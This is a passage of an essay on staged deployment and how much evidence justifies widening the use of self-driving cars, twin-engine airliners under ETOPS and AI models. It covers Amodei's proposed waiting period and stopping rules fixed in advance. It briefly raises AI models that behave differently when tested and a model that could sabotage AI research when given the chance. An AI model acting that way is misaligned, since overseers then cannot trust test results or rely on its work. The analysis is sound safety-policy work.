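Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, objects that this kind of bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. In his slides *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he applies the term both to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", like the one above, and to companies' phased releases of software updates. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a summary of the slides, concludes that "safety testing" with no driver in the car is itself unsafe.

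Suppose a company releases an update in phases, and the update makes its cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. The first phase covers a million miles, with a 90% chance that nobody dies. If nobody does, the company expands to ten million miles, where it should expect about one death. Starting small limits the number of deaths, but the company still learns about the fault through the death of someone who never agreed to take part.

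Koopman suggests basing each expansion on the safety case instead, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. Suppose the argument relies on the car detecting road workers from 100 metres away. The company can check this with an alert safety driver on board, and stop expanding the first time the car doesn't detect a worker until 60 metres away, even if nobody is hurt. Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly proposes basing the decision to deploy on testing combined with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

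The two positions are closer than they look, because Bishop and colleagues also need good engineering evidence before the first step. They still differ on how much doubt is acceptable. A regulator can use the formula from Bishop and colleagues to work out how large the risk is, but not to decide whether the public should bear it. Koopman's approach seems better where a system gives plenty of harmless warnings, such as engine shutdowns on airliners, before it does harm.

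### How twin-engine airliners crossed oceans

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but it then needs to reach an airport before the other fails. In 1953, American regulators restricted aircraft with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, and in 1964 they exempted those with three, according to the FAA's *AC 120-42B*. As jet engines became more reliable, regulators raised the limit for approved twin-engine aircraft to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 (Boeing, *ETOPS*, 2018). These extended operations are called ETOPS.

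| Longest permitted diversion | Engine shutdowns in flight | Usual service experience |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | at most 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet |
| 180 minutes | at most 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | a year of 120-minute operation |

The first shutdown rate comes from the FAA's *Appendix K* and the second from Defense Daily, which reported that the fleet was achieving about 0.01. The service requirements are in a Federal Register (2003) notice.

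These thresholds worked because shutdowns were common enough to count and rarely hurt anyone. At the 120-minute threshold, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about 12 shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Failure of both engines, the accident regulators feared, was far too rare to measure. At the 180-minute threshold, an eight-hour flight has about a one in 3,000 chance of a shutdown. The chance that the second engine then fails independently during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000, so both happen on about one flight in 50 million.

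The risk of losing both engines in this way is proportional to the length of the diversion times the square of the shutdown rate. Going from 120 to 180 minutes makes the diversion 1.5 times as long, but the stricter limit cuts the permitted shutdown rate to 0.4 of its previous value. The permitted risk is therefore 0.4² × 1.5, or about a quarter, of its earlier level. Regulators allowed longer flights only when the evidence supported a lower risk on each one.

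The calculation fails if one cause stops both engines, such as running out of fuel or the same maintenance mistake on each. A low shutdown rate also isn't evidence that the cargo hold's fire-suppression system will last for three hours. The FAA's final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), therefore covers fuel exhaustion, cargo fires, decompression and maintenance as well as shutdown rates. It also requires manufacturers to report problems. The FAA averages the shutdown rate over the latest 12 months, so a recent deterioration soon becomes visible even after years of good service.

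Records from other aircraft can reduce the required hours, but a significant portion of those hours must still come from the specific combination of aircraft and engine. AI developers who rely on an earlier system's record have no comparable rule.

### Why the Boeing 777 did not have to wait

The Boeing 777 was approved for extended flights when it entered service in 1995. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) let it qualify without the service experience that earlier aircraft had needed, provided Boeing supplied other evidence. Boeing designed out known causes of earlier shutdowns, and tested the engines through thousands of simulated flights on the ground and the aircraft through about 1,000 flights in the air. It also had to track and resolve the problems these tests revealed.

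This was a reasonable substitute because engineers had decades of experience with why jet engines stop. They could reproduce the important stresses, such as repeated take-offs, and an engine does not behave differently because it is being tested. AI developers still know much less about why a model misbehaves, and some models do behave differently in tests.

### Staged access to AI models

The AI version of this approach is iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of increasingly capable models and learns from the use of each. OpenAI has defended it since 2023, arguing that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Gradual releases also give institutions time to adapt. The argument is good when failures are frequent and reversible, because users find them quickly and the developer can fix them before more people depend on the model.

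Developers can also widen access to a single model in stages. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result, such as finding reports of similar equipment failures, and allowing irreversible actions only after the controls have worked in the field. Anthropic instead limited who used the model first, offering Mythos Preview to a small group of outside customers.

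Choosing the first users reduces the harm a bad model can do, but it also makes their record less representative. A trial with fifty vetted companies may show how often a model deletes the wrong file, but not how it responds to criminals, whom the developer has kept out. In the next stage, the developer then has to either have skilled testers attack the model or accept some of the risk that the first stage avoided.

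### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared AI models to aircraft, and in June 2026 he argued for FAA-style regulation with mandatory technical testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, its developer could not use it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

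Amodei's main purpose is to keep AI from accelerating its own development out of control. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14-day waits by about 37 days. The delays would be short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. These forecasts depend on uncertain models of how AI research will speed up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop.

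Waiting could also produce a record if people use the model for other work in the meantime. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious incidents, calculated with the rule of three, after a wait in which none occurred.

| Use during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks a day | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100,000 tasks a day | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 3 million |
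| 10 million tasks a day | 1 in 47 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 300 million |

Two weeks of heavy use would therefore provide more evidence about ordinary failures than three months of light use. But heavy use cannot replace time if a failure develops slowly. A model that fails only after 30 days on one project will not fail that way during a 14-day wait, even if a million copies are running.

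These bounds also assume that someone notices every incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a 90-day wait would have ended long before the discovery. The wait would not be of much use unless the company searched the transcripts during it.

The greatest weakness is that the waiting period forbids the use in question, so no record of that use builds up. A model might complete millions of ordinary programming tasks safely and still sabotage AI research when it gets the chance. Controlled trials on research tasks, with the results kept out of any new model, would fill some of this gap. Whether Amodei's rule would allow such trials would depend on how legislators worded it.

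Suppose ordinary use is a fair guide to how a model will behave on research tasks, and the model completes 100,000 ordinary tasks a day for 60 days without a serious incident. Its developer then wants to give it a million research tasks a day. An assessor who began 92% confident that the model had no dangerous faults could allow 30 million more tasks, or a month of this work, while one who began 50% confident could allow 1.2 million, or little more than a day.

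### When does the evidence expire?

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of an AI system's reliability expires when its model, reference documents or tools change. They also want developers to record any change to a prompt, policy or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If a system updates itself, engineers should treat each update as a repair to a numbered version, test it independently and compare the failure record before and after the update. A person should confirm any update with serious consequences.

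Applied literally, the rule would prevent many AI products from ever building up a long record. A product that handles 100,000 tasks a day and changes every 30 days completes only 3 million tasks per version. Even with no serious incidents, that is too few tasks to show that the serious-incident rate is below one in a million.

Discarding the whole record after every small change would waste evidence, but retesting only the affected parts requires knowing which parts those are. That is difficult with a language model, because a new sentence in the prompt can alter behaviour on apparently unrelated tasks. A sensible compromise is to treat the changed version as a replacement system and count the old record only alongside evidence that the new version is no worse.

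### Rules to fix in advance

A developer that decides what counts as success after seeing the results can almost always find a standard its system meets. Suppose a company requires 3 million consecutive tasks without a serious incident before it expands operation, and its system's true rate is 2 serious incidents per million tasks. The chance that the first 3 million tasks are free of serious incidents is only 0.25%. But if the company restarts the count after each incident, it will get the required run after about 200 million tasks on average. At 10 million tasks a day, that takes about 20 days, even if the system has not become any safer.

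The company should therefore say beforehand how long each stage will last, how many restarts it will allow and what it must fix before a restart. It should report the failed attempts along with the successful one. The following rules would suit an AI agent whose developer accepts 10 minor incidents per million tasks.

| Trigger | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| The model, its data, tools or permissions change | Start a new record and retest before expanding |
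| Use reaches the confidence horizon | Hold use at its present level |
| Reviewers check a smaller share of the agent's work | Stop expanding until coverage recovers |
| 17 or more minor incidents occur in a million tasks | Pause and find the cause |
| A severe incident occurs, or an old one comes to light | Return to the previous stage and search earlier records |

The threshold of 17 is a compromise. At the accepted rate, chance alone would cause a pause in about 3% of stages. If the true rate had doubled, the rule would cause a pause in about 78% of stages. A lower threshold would catch more real increases but cause more false alarms, which might tempt managers to ignore the rule.

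Under the severe-incident rule, a single event should return the system to the previous stage without waiting for statistical evidence, because one such event may cause more harm than anyone agreed to accept. This requires the company to keep the previous stage workable. If it has already dismissed the people who used to approve the agent's commands, it can't quickly bring them back.

Someone other than the team that wants to expand operation should decide whether a trigger has occurred. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend its training delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That commitment would be easier to check if the company published, before January, what results would satisfy it.
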